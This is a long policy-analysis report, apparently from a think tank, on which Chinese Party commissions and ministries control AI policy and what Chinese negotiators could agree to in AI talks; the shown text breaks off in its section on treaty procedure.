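The CSTC began so quietly that the date of its first meeting is uncertain. On 17 July 2023, MOST posted on its website that its officials were studying the meeting's results. Nobody seems to have noticed the post until state media picked it up in August, according to Zheng's *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance*. The Diplomat's *The Party Rules China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (2023) dates the meeting to 10 July, but the South China Morning Post gives that as the date of MOST's study session. Trivium guessed early June, because the tone of MOST's notices changed around then. The commission therefore probably first met by 10 July, and possibly weeks earlier.

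The other bodies created by the 2023 plan had started work with official press coverage. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post suggested several reasons for treating this one differently, including fear of espionage and possible links to the armed forces. Some also cited Made in China 2025, an industrial plan whose publicity had alarmed the US government. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said a commission can easily keep its minutes secret, but it is much harder to hide what a whole country's laboratories, universities and companies are doing.

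The chair's name was not made public for 15 months. In June 2024, Xinhua reported that Ding had addressed a national science conference as head of the commission, as Zheng noted in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Naughton and colleagues had expected Xi to chair it, with Ding as deputy. They had also argued that the CSTC's success depended on strong, committed leadership and that it would become dominant if Xi was in charge, so Ding's appointment affects that prediction too.

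Ding is a good substitute in some ways. He was Xi's chief of staff, worked for years at a materials research institute in Shanghai, and is the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. Goodrich thinks Xi wanted someone who knew the field. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society thought the appointment suggested that Xi felt secure enough to delegate. But a dispute with a body led by Xi or another Standing Committee member would probably have to go higher than Ding.

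Yin Hejun, the science minister, also directs the commission's office. Yin specializes in microwave technology and remote sensing, spent two decades at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and helped lead crewed space and lunar missions. Sheehan's 2026 guide still lists Yin in both posts.

Most of what outsiders know about the CSTC's work comes from Goodrich, who pieced it together from ministry and local government notices for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). A Beijing city report indicated that the commission had met at least three times by January 2024, and other notices point to a meeting every quarter. It appears to have a smaller standing committee that can do some work between full meetings. The natural resources ministry has disclosed that it belongs to the commission, but there is no full list of members.

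Most of the decisions Goodrich found concern funding and locations. The commission approved a national project for exploring and mining deep underground, and the finance ministry's rules for funding local science. Its office approved a new laboratory in Xinjiang for very deep oil. In November 2023 it issued a plan that named Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong area as international innovation centres, with smaller regional centres in Wuhan, Xi'an and Chengdu-Chongqing. The office also sends reports on scientific developments in China and abroad to the commission's members and to ministries. These reports may matter more for AI than the decisions do, because they give MOST a regular way to tell senior officials what new models can do.

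Goodrich found almost no public reference to the CSTC in connection with AI or semiconductors, but thinks it is "almost certainly" active on both in private. The lack of public references is weak evidence either way. A mining agency or a provincial government gains prestige from announcing that the commission has approved its project, while a laboratory working on AI chips under American sanctions has good reason to keep quiet. But the reform also left the CSTC with tools that fit state laboratories and state projects better than private AI companies, so it could in fact have less influence on AI than on mining.

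### What Ding says about AI

Ding has spoken about AI in public, though usually as vice-premier. When asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 how to make AI benefit everyone, he said that a driver who is unsure of the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence, and that China would not join an unrestrained race between countries. In the transcript published by Geopolitechs (2025), he also warned that uncontrolled competition would bring "gray rhino" risks, meaning obvious dangers that people ignore. He said the UN's work on nuclear and biological security offered lessons for AI, and that the UN should have the central role in making the rules.

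In April 2026 Ding spoke at a conference on digital development in Fuzhou. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), he began with self-reliance, saying that China's AI industry had to find its own path to withstand outside pressure. He then called for wider use of AI in the economy, closer work between companies along the supply chain, and international cooperation on computing power, data and talent. He ended with safety, calling for stronger regulation and for AI that always remains under human control.

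Ding's first speech emphasizes caution and his second competition, but much of the difference is explained by their audiences, since the first was foreign and the second Chinese. Both speeches combine development with control, and neither accepts a limit on what Chinese laboratories may build. They are good evidence of what the leadership is willing to say about AI, but not of what the CSTC has decided, because the reports of both speeches identify Ding by his Standing Committee and State Council posts and don't mention the commission.

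### From the national AI plan to the ethics rules

MOST once had a much more prominent role in AI. In 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, China's first national AI strategy. Sheehan thinks MOST was probably the plan's lead author and is certain that it led the implementation. In the following years, the ministry's expert committees published principles for AI ethics and governance. Some of the language in those principles survives in later documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese diplomats still cite.

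The ministry also led the push to make ethics reviews compulsory in sensitive areas of research. In September 2023 it and nine other bodies issued trial measures, and according to their notice, the Communist Party's new science commission had agreed to the text. Under Article 4, organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

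These measures are among the few published documents that link the CSTC to a rule covering AI, and they came only months after the commission's first meeting. The signatories included the education, industry and agriculture ministries, the health commission, the main academies and the armed forces' science and technology commission. The military signature shows that a text the CSTC had approved could cover both civilian and military research. The CAC did not sign. The measures treated AI as one of several kinds of research with ethical risks, and left the control of AI products to other bodies.

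MOST soon lost the lead on the review requirements. According to Sheehan, the industry ministry took charge when the government wrote them into a final regulation in 2025, and MOST has been less involved in domestic AI rules since the reform. MOST also lost the lead on national strategy. It had led the implementation of the 2017 plan, but the NDRC is leading the implementation of the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy.

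The 2023 reform probably explains part of this, since it gave the industry ministry the planning of high-tech industry and most of MOST's contact with companies. It cannot explain all of it, because MOST still led on the ethics measures six months after the plan came out. Between 2017 and 2025, AI also changed from largely a research subject for the state to fund into a product that companies sold to the public. Officials who deal with industry would have had a stronger claim to it under almost any division of duties.

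The ethics rules also count against The Diplomat's early prediction that the CSTC would grow into a "super-agency" that made rules for everything from laboratories to markets. The Diplomat expected it to follow the path of the CAC, which began in 2014 as an internet agency and gained wide powers through a series of laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. The CSTC has gained control over research funding. But in AI regulation, MOST has lost work to another ministry since becoming the commission's office, and Sheehan now describes its role there as largely indirect.

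### The envoys to Britain and Paris

China's choice of officials for international AI summits shows a similar move away from MOST. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a MOST vice-minister and former AI scientist, to the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. It sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who oversees the industry ministry, to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

Zhang, a vice-premier, was the senior envoy to Paris, although the Asia Society has named a MOST vice-minister. Sheehan reports that China received an early invitation for a leader to attend, which a vice-minister would not match. A MOST official may have travelled with the delegation.

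Sheehan offers two explanations for the difference in rank. The Paris summit put less emphasis on safety than the British one, so an official responsible for industry was a natural choice. China was also more engaged with the Paris summit, partly because France invited it early, whereas Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute. Some of the difference between Wu and Zhang may therefore reflect diplomatic courtesy rather than which institution was in charge of AI. Still, Beijing sent Zhang, the vice-premier for industry, when it could have sent Ding, who outranks him, chairs the CSTC and had discussed AI at Davos only weeks before.

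## Which other Party bodies have a say over AI?

Three more Party commissions have authority over parts of AI policy. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the CAC, which registers AI models and sets the tests they must pass. The Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission handles economic policy, and the Central National Security Commission handles state security. Xi chairs the economic and security commissions, and Cai Qi reportedly chairs the cyberspace one. A foreign government that wanted China to change how it tests AI models would therefore need the agreement of officials who answer to Cai, even if Wang Yi and Ding Xuexiang supported the change.

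### Model testing and the cyberspace commission

The government created the CAC in 2011 to tighten control of the internet, according to the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021). Three years later, Xi set up the Party commission that the CAC serves. The agency still belongs partly to the state, and the State Council announced a new deputy director for it, Zhang Yongjun, in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

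Companies need the CAC's clearance to offer generative AI services to the Chinese public. They file their services with the agency, and developers of large language models also go through a security assessment. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) traces this system to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The regulation created a compulsory register and gave officials practice in deciding what to ask companies about their products. The CAC then adapted the register for generative AI. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

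The CAC designed its tests mainly to control political speech. Sheehan explains that the CAC wanted to keep AI from disrupting China's existing controls on online content. Its specialist teams check how reliably a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.

Over about the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to work on psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents. In 2025 the CAC's standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre published the second version of an AI safety framework, which covers loss of human control and misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A third version followed in September 2026. According to a *Guangming Daily* commentary, it sets baselines for agents that act on their own and covers measures from checks on training data to monitoring after release.

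Much of the enforcement still concerns content. That same month, the commission's office reported on a campaign against false information and impersonation made with AI. It had removed more than 5.6 million items, penalised 49,000 accounts and acted against 2,400 websites and apps. These figures cover the policing of what people publish, so they are little evidence of whether the CAC could recognise a model that was dangerous in other ways. The agency probably has more practice in compulsory testing than any other in China, but much of that testing is of a kind that foreign governments do not want to discuss.

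Sheehan also doubts that the CAC has much experience discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials. He thinks it could lead a working group on testing but is an unlikely choice to head a whole delegation.

### Cai Qi's posts

The claim that Cai chairs the cyberspace commission comes from insiders. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cited three officials, one of whom said Cai had taken over in the first half of 2023. The Party had not announced the change, and the news became public only in March 2024, as Trivium China's *Cai Qi rules China’s cyberspace* (2024) shows. The Party usually reveals such posts in its accounts of meetings, but Xinhua's report of a July 2023 cybersecurity meeting did not mention a change of chair. Cai was the most senior official there and read out a directive from Xi, which is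 consistent with the insiders' account but does not prove it.

Sheehan's 2026 guide presents the appointment as fact, but the Asia Society refers only to Cai's "positions" in the cyberspace and national security commissions.

According to the South China Morning Post, this was the first time since 2012 that Xi had handed one of his many chairmanships to someone else. Cai still answers to Xi and reports the commission's decisions to him. One of the newspaper's sources called Cai the natural choice because the commission's work is mostly spreading the Party's messages online. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, has a similar combination of duties, since he runs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. A proposal to test models for dangerous capabilities would therefore go to people whose main job is controlling information.

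Cai's other posts give him more influence than the cyberspace commission alone would. He ranks fifth in the Party and, as director of the Central General Office, is Xi's chief of staff. In June 2026 he became president of the National Academy of Governance, Xinhua reported. The Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly because Cai is above the cyberspace system. This prediction is based on the organisation chart, but it is plausible because few officials can have easier access to Xi.

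### State security

Cai is also a vice-chair of the Central National Security Commission. The other two vice-chairs are Premier Li Qiang and Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature, according to the Party's account of a May 2023 meeting. Xi, who chairs the commission, and the three vice-chairs are four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, so no other part of the leadership could easily overrule them.

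At that meeting, the members agreed to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", RNA News reported. So the commission has taken up AI, but the quoted phrase does not assign a task to any agency.

The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, also works in the commission's field, and Sheehan reports that it takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In the article, Chen described two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the start of a new stage in cyber conflict. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically.

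Chen also listed foreign technology controls and espionage through AI tools among the dangers. An American offer to cooperate against cyber misuse would therefore come from a country he already associates with the threat. The offer might still interest him, because the same models endanger Chinese infrastructure. But his ministry would have strong reasons not to reveal the weaknesses in Chinese systems or how it looks for them.

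The article also shows how the portfolios overlap. Chen published it in the CAC's own magazine, and the first risk on the list was using AI to spread political rumours, which is the CAC's main concern. The Ministry of Public Security also has a claim, because its cybersecurity bureau regulates the security of companies' networks.

Neither the police nor the intelligence service appeared among the Chinese participants at the 2024 talks in Geneva or the 2025 talks with Britain. If cyber misuse came up in future talks, the delegation might have to consult both agencies remotely, which would make a quick answer unlikely.

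The military answers to a separate Party commission, the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The Commission's own science and technology commission tracks commercial AI breakthroughs through teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen.

### Economic policy and He Lifeng

The Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission has a less specific connection to AI. It oversees economic policy, which affects how much China invests in computing power and what it might trade for access to foreign chips. But its authority over these questions is inferred from that role, as the accounts of its leadership do not link it to any particular AI decision.

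Xi chairs the commission and Li Qiang is vice-chair. He Lifeng, a vice-premier and Politburo member, runs its office. In the State Council, he oversees finance, monetary policy and domestic commerce. He also handles trade negotiations with the United States, which brought him into the 2026 AI dialogue. Unlike Cai and Ding, he does not sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. Running the commission's office partly makes up for this, because it lets him prepare papers for a body that Xi chairs.

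Chips are the AI subject closest to He's work. The Ministry of Commerce manages China's export controls, and the Asia Society says it has more direct leverage over policy than the foreign ministry. But the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology, capital or national security. The NDRC also plans China's domestic chip industry. In November 2026 it promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key fields (Ma and Wang, 2026, *China’s top economic planner pledges to take ‘extraordinary measures’*). Integrated circuits are among the six industries that China has singled out for growth by 2030.

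### The NDRC's unpublished task

The NDRC had only a limited role in AI policy before 2023, mostly in building computing infrastructure. Sheehan dates the change to the debut of ChatGPT, which alarmed China's leaders by showing how far their companies had fallen behind. For the previous two years the leadership had imposed heavy fines and new restrictions on technology firms. It then reconsidered the balance between control and growth, and apparently gave the NDRC its unpublished coordinating job. Sheehan does not know how, or how well, the coordination works in practice, and could not confirm that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group for it.

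The Asia Society describes a reported leading group for the semiconductor industry, which has its office at the NDRC and includes a separate AI organisation. Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair, runs the AI organisation. Huang could be the vice-chair Sheehan heard about, but neither source makes the connection, and an AI unit within a chip group might have a much narrower job than coordinating all AI policy.

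The best public evidence for the NDRC's role is the generative AI regulation of July 2023. The CAC's April draft required training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. The final text was softer, and the NDRC signed it second of seven bodies, after the CAC. Signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Around the same time, the NDRC was promoting reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence.

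But pressure from the NDRC may not be why the CAC softened the rules. Singer and Sheehan also describe public criticism from Chinese scholars and quiet lobbying by companies, including Baidu, and the final text adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The NDRC's signature shows only that it had gained a formal role in AI regulation.

The NDRC has since gained other AI work. It leads the "AI+" plan, and its officials presented the next stage, which runs to 2030, at a news conference in November 2026, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). One of the plan's six areas is global cooperation, which includes international AI governance and work through the United Nations, according to a summary by the translator David Cowhig. The foreign ministry also covers these subjects.

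A dispute over an AI safety institute also ended in the NDRC's favour. In 2024 Chinese experts urged the government to create one, partly in the hope that China could join a new international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that different parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government eventually settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is formally outside the government, but people told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC.

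In 2023, a new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's data policy powers. The aim was to put data to economic use. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

All this makes the NDRC's coordinating role likely. It is less clear that it can settle a serious dispute, since it cannot give orders to the CAC. Its influence over money and major projects would help it persuade other agencies, but it would probably need a senior leader's support to overcome a firm refusal.

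### Ding, He and the NDRC

The NDRC can turn to several senior leaders. Ding formally oversees it, along with public finance, as executive vice-premier. Its personal ties are to He Lifeng, who was vice-chair and then chair between 2014 and 2022. His protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Ding and He Lifeng work under Li Qiang in the State Council, and He Lifeng also works under Li in the economic commission.

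The formal line to Ding is on record. Sheehan and the Asia Society, both outside observers, judge that He also still has influence, which is reasonable given how much Party careers depend on patrons. But a shared past does not establish whose instructions Zheng would follow if Ding and He disagreed. Sheehan says he does not know what the NDRC's many connections mean overall, though he thinks they would be useful for a delegation leader.

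The Asia Society thinks this overlap is deliberate, and that Xi has divided AI among senior leaders so that no single chain of command controls it. Several agencies would probably have shared responsibility for AI anyway, because it affects censorship, growth and security. A dispute between the CAC and the NDRC could become one between Cai and Ding. Neither has a clear right to overrule the other, so Xi might have to decide.

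The table shows which agency would probably speak for China on each of five subjects, and which Party commission is above it. "Documented" means official texts or published accounts of an agency's duties support the entry. "Inferred" means the entry is based on the body's general field or on analysts' judgement.

| Subject | Agency that would speak | Party commission above it |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | CAC (documented) | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (documented) |
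| Cyber misuse | CAC, after consulting the state security and public security ministries (inferred) | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, for the CAC (documented); Central National Security Commission, for state security (inferred) |
| Chips | Ministry of Commerce on export controls (documented); NDRC on domestic industry (documented) | Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission (inferred) |
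| Scientific risk | MOST (inferred) | CSTC (documented) |
| Global governance | MFA (documented) | CFAC (documented) |

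## Do the commissions make AI decisions or approve what ministries draft?

Ministries and agencies write most of China's AI policy, while the Party bodies above them set its direction and approve the result. The rules on generative AI, the "AI+" plan and the national AI safety association all seem to fit this pattern. No published account shows a Party commission drafting or amending any of the three. But the commissions work largely in private, and they may have chosen the goals or settled disputes without this being visible in the final texts.

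### The generative AI rules

The 2023 rules grew out of earlier work on deepfakes, which Chinese regulators call "deep synthesis". Face-swap videos had drawn public attention, and between 2017 and 2020 the concern moved through the bureaucracy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Regulators took stopgap steps against particular uses and asked policy analysts and technical bodies to study broader measures. In December 2020, the Central Committee issued a five-year outline on the rule of law, the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

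In the process Sheehan (2023) describes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the Party approves an issue for regulation before the rule is drafted. The CAC brings its concerns to the highest decision-making bodies, including the Central Committee. Once the Committee approves an issue, the CAC writes the draft, often with help from scholars at think tanks attached to other ministries. It then gets those ministries to sign the final text, which helps with enforcement. The cyberspace commission would be the obvious route to the Central Committee, because the CAC is its office, but Sheehan does not mention it.

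The CAC and two ministries finished the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT's release. The rules technically covered most generative AI, but CAC officials thought them inadequate. Labels on fake videos would do little about chatbot text, and the rules did not apply to services that run offline. The CAC published a new draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. That speed suggests the CAC was using authority it already had, although it could have obtained new approval in private.

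The final text came out in July, after scholars and companies had objected to the draft, and gave equal weight to development and safety. It asked companies to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their data, whereas the draft had in effect required them to guarantee it. It also exempted companies that did not offer services to the public in China. The scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the change by titling an analysis with a phrase common in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The CAC's standards committee later drafted detailed security requirements, which Singer and Sheehan describe as still burdensome but clearer about how to comply.

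The only visible link between a Party commission and this process is the CAC, which also serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Leadership of that commission reportedly passed from Xi to Cai Qi around the time of the draft, but nothing published connects either of them to the changes. Shortly before the final text appeared, Sheehan noted that state media had not described Xi as directing AI regulation, though they often do so in other fields. The rules also lacked the uncompromising approach Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions.

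The top leadership may have had more influence over who took part. Giving the NDRC, an agency responsible for growth, a say in the rules could have changed them without any leader editing the text. Which body gave the NDRC its coordinating role is unknown.

### "AI+"

The "AI+" slogan was in use for years before it became a national plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces it to a 2016 plan for AI and the internet. Shanghai used it for a pilot zone in 2019, and Beijing's city government applied it to health care and public services in 2020. It entered the national government's annual work report in March 2024. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan still called it a "policy meme" because it rallied officials around a goal without assigning duties to any ministry.

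The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), issued in August, is addressed to provincial governments and the State Council's own ministries. It sets targets of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for the penetration rate of AI agents and new smart devices. The last section directs the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination" and other departments to adapt the plan to their circumstances. It also calls for the Party's leadership throughout, but the document names no Party commission.

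That omission is only weak evidence that no commission was involved, because the State Council uses such documents to instruct its own bodies and has no need to list earlier Party meetings in them. Singer and Sheehan say the leadership announced the initiative at the 2024 Central Economic Work Conference, an annual gathering of Party and government leaders, although the slogan had already appeared in that year's work report. If a commission did consider the plan, it was presumably the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, since it covers economic policy and He Lifeng, who runs its office, used to head the NDRC.

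Ministries then began to write their own plans. In the first week of September, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC published an energy plan with the goal of reaching a world-leading position by 2030. Days later, a vice-minister of industry promised a roadmap for manufacturing. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the State Council's AI strategies "wish lists" that ministries turn into working policy, often without direct input from the State Council or the Politburo Standing Committee. If they are right, officials well below any commission will decide much of what "AI+" means in practice.

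### The safety association

The idea for China's AI safety association came from scientists and policy scholars. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and the AI scientist Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*.

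That same month, a full meeting of the Central Committee set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". This is the clearest Party decision in this case. The decision did not mention an institute, and the official explanation of it referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

Rival groups then put themselves forward. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024, the AI researcher Zeng Yi presented a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name the association used at its launch in Paris five months later. Either officials adopted an expert's proposal as national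 policy, or Zeng already knew what they had in mind.

Parts of the bureaucracy were also competing. Sheehan does not say which, but the association's membership gives some hints. It includes two institutes under the industry ministry. One of them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had been a minor player in international AI policy, and Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent industrial development against the safety specialists. Tsinghua University supplies the association's address and telephone number, and the NDRC reportedly oversees the association.

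The result looks like a bargain that gave most of the contenders a share. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described the association as a loose network with no secretariat, and suggested that the government might not yet have decided on its approach. Singer and colleagues are more positive about the design, which lets the government avoid choosing one contender over the others.

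None of these accounts mentions a commission, although the CFAC would have had good reason to take an interest in the association's diplomatic purpose. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, the association describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign safety institutes.

The timing also suggests that no commission made the matter a priority. The international network of institutes that the experts hoped China could join held its first meeting in the United States in November 2024. Chinese officials argued through the late summer and autumn, and the association appeared only in February 2025. A commission could have settled the dispute in time for the meeting. Either the dispute never reached one, or the members did not think the meeting was worth the effort.

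### The case for the commissions

The reform plans make commissions responsible for "top-level design", and their senior members can settle disputes that ministers cannot. Hope, Johnson and colleagues call them the key bodies that coordinate across the system in *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*. The commissions have no legal means of enforcement, but their lack of outside oversight has made them powerful tools for Xi.

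A commission can also have influence without intervening. Ministries know roughly what their leaders will accept and draft accordingly. In 2018 Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. Sheehan expects no AI decision to contradict Xi's stated wishes. If a ministry anticipates those wishes correctly, the commission has nothing to correct, and outsiders see only the ministry's work. The lack of visible intervention in the three decisions therefore doesn't show whether the commissions were powerful or idle.

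The ethics review measures of September 2023 are better evidence because the CSTC formally agreed to the text. MOST had led the work, so the CSTC seems to have approved a ministry's draft. Whether the CSTC changed the draft first is not public.

The NDRC's rise also suggests that some decisions come from the top. In April 2025, Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected pressure for growth to strengthen MOST and the industry ministry and weaken the security-minded agencies. The industry ministry has gained some work, but MOST's role has shrunk and the NDRC's has grown the most. Bargaining among the agencies already involved would not easily have produced that result, because the NDRC had little to do with AI policy before 2023. A more likely explanation is that senior leaders chose a new coordinator, although they may have done so outside any commission.

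### The case for the ministries

Commissions meet too rarely to write detailed rules. Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025) reports that the reform commission, which Xi chairs, met seven times between October 2022 and September 2025. It had met at least 15 times by the same point in Xi's previous term. The CSTC seems to meet about once a quarter. At that pace, members can approve a plan or choose between two options, but they will not revise a regulation on training data clause by clause. The commissions' offices could do more between meetings, but they are often inside the ministries that write the drafts.

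The public record of the reform commission's meetings is incomplete. The figures for the commission came from a Party research institute and included one meeting that nobody had announced. In the previous term, the commission held 29 meetings but acknowledged only 27. Trivium thinks the unannounced meetings probably dealt with sensitive subjects such as economic security. AI could easily be in the same category, so a count of announced meetings may be least reliable for the decisions most relevant to this report.

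Scholars have long argued that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the idea of fragmented authoritarianism in the 1980s, largely from research on energy policy, where agencies that could not command one another had to build agreement step by step. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find a similar pattern in AI policy. Public backlash against a use of AI tends to bring tighter controls, and foreign competition tends to loosen them, with different ministries gaining influence each time. In Sheehan's model of Chinese AI regulation, scholars, journalists and companies also play a large role by debating solutions before officials write them down, though Xi's priorities limit what anyone may propose.

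Research on leading groups and commissions puts more weight on the leader. Victor Shih, for example, argued that Xi used leading groups to get around colleagues who might block him. *Reshaping the State* argues more broadly that Party rules and institutions may discipline ordinary officials but do not limit the supreme leader. On this view, fragmented authoritarianism describes China before Xi moved so much authority into Party bodies.

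The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because they study different stages of a decision. Researchers who study leading groups look at who chairs them and who can veto a policy, while those who study bargaining look at where a policy's wording came from. In AI policy, they can often trace that wording to think tanks and ministries. Both schools can be right about the same regulation. But researchers who study bargaining will tend to overstate the role of scholars and ministries, because these groups publish drafts and commission offices rarely do.

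Xi can also decide without a commission. Sheehan cites Xi's decision to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government. Xi also gave ministries feedback on their plans to crack down on private tutoring. As of 2023, Sheehan saw no such micromanagement in AI. Xi warned about AI's risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Because Xi chairs so many bodies, it may matter little in practice which one formally takes a decision, but it is also harder to credit any one commission with AI policy.

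### The June 2025 rules

On 30 June 2025, the Politburo reviewed regulations on how the commissions and similar bodies should work. Hope and colleagues say this was the first public mention of such rules, and that the announcement did not make clear whether the leaders were amending an existing internal text or preparing a new one. The Party did not release the regulations with the announcement.

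According to Xinhua, the rules standardise how these bodies are set up, what they are responsible for and how they operate. The Politburo told them to do their jobs and coordinate without overstepping or taking over the work of others. They should research questions in depth and "propose practical and effective policy measures". For AI, this would mean that the cyberspace commission could set the aims of a new regulation and check on progress, while the CAC and other agencies wrote and enforced it. AI policy already worked roughly this way, so the rules may have changed little in this field. But the warning against overstepping suggests that some commissions had done so, or that the leadership feared they would.

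Outsiders quickly read the announcement as a clue to Xi's position. Hope and colleagues suggest that Xi might be using the rules to make the system carry out his agenda more reliably, or that other leaders might be using them to make Xi follow procedure. As evidence for the second possibility, they note that the official account did not call Xi the Party's "core" or cite his thought as a guide. Only two of the other 27 accounts of Politburo meetings in that term left out both. But those two meetings dealt with fairly mundane business, so the omission may mean nothing.

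Others thought Xi was delegating by choice. Early in Xi's third term, Vanessa Cai's *Signs of Chinese President Xi Jinping delegating more to hand-picked deputies* reported that he was appearing at fewer top-level meetings. By 2025, The Straits Times was reporting that some of his commissions met less often and that in others, trusted lieutenants were carrying out his agenda. In The Hitavada's *Xi sparks speculation about power transition*, an anonymous analyst said the rules might prepare for Xi's retirement, while other experts thought a leader who pays less attention to daily details needs a way to make sure others follow his priorities.

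A third group, including Table.Media's *Despite all rumors* (2025), argued that the rules were meant to consolidate Xi's power by institutionalising it, and Bishop leaned the same way. An observer had made a similar point in 2020, when the Party was preparing rules for its top policymaking bodies, telling Mai in *Xi Jinping to tighten grip on power with new rules* that they belonged to a long project to regulate almost everything, with personal power "always embedded". In December 2025 the Central Committee also revised its regulations on the Party's working bodies, the departments and offices that carry out its decisions. Xinhua's *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025) said the new version imposed stricter political requirements and standardised how these bodies operate.

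A leader who delegates a commission's chair to a deputy has more use for written limits as a routine control than one who chairs every meeting and can correct the commission in person. Of ten bodies that the rules probably cover, Hope and colleagues count five that Xi does not head. Two of the five, the cyberspace commission under Cai Qi and the CSTC under Ding Xuexiang, matter directly to AI. The theory that Xi was losing power now looks weaker, since he was still conducting China's diplomacy with Washington in person in September 2026.

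### What probably reaches a commission

Large research commitments are the best-documented case. The CSTC has the power to decide the state's major projects, so a new national laboratory for AI safety would almost certainly need its approval. If several agencies would have to carry out a promise to a foreign government, that promise should go to the CFAC, at least if someone classes it as "major".

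Disputes between the CAC and the NDRC over the balance between control and growth are also likely to reach more senior leaders, because neither agency can overrule the other. Decisions about a national AI law probably do too. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then set it aside as economic problems took priority. That choice affected nearly every agency with an interest in AI, so someone senior to them presumably made or approved it, but there is no public record of who did.

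Most other decisions are probably made below the commissions. The CAC handles filings for hundreds of generative AI services, and senior leaders are very unlikely to review them one by one. Ministries also seem to decide technical standards, plans for single industries and the wording of ordinary regulations, even if a commission later hears a report on them. A dispute between agencies can also end in a compromise with no sign of a ruling from above, as happened with the safety association.

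Rules like those of 2023 are the hardest to classify. Most likely, senior leaders decided to give growth more weight, and the agencies and their advisers then worked out what that meant for training data and chatbots. A commission may have endorsed the leaders' decision. If China wanted to make tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory, the CAC's standards committee could write the tests, but someone more senior would probably have to decide whether they could delay a Chinese company's model.

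## What can a Chinese ministry negotiator agree to without asking Beijing?

A Chinese ministry negotiator can agree to anything the delegation's instructions already cover, to practical matters such as dates and agendas, and to small changes of wording. A ministry can also make some agreements in its own name if they concern only its own work and raise no major issue. A serious commitment on AI would rarely qualify, because several agencies would have to carry it out. The negotiator would have to refer it to Beijing.

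China publishes its rules for making treaties. For less formal talks, such as the 2024 Geneva meeting, the public rules are mostly the Party's general ones on when officials must ask for instructions. Outsiders have to infer the rest from the treaty procedure and how ministries usually work.

### How a delegation gets its instructions

Under Article 5 of the 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, the lead ministry begins by submitting a recommendation to negotiate, along with a Chinese draft of the agreement. Its superiors therefore consider the talks and the text together, often before the other side has presented its position.

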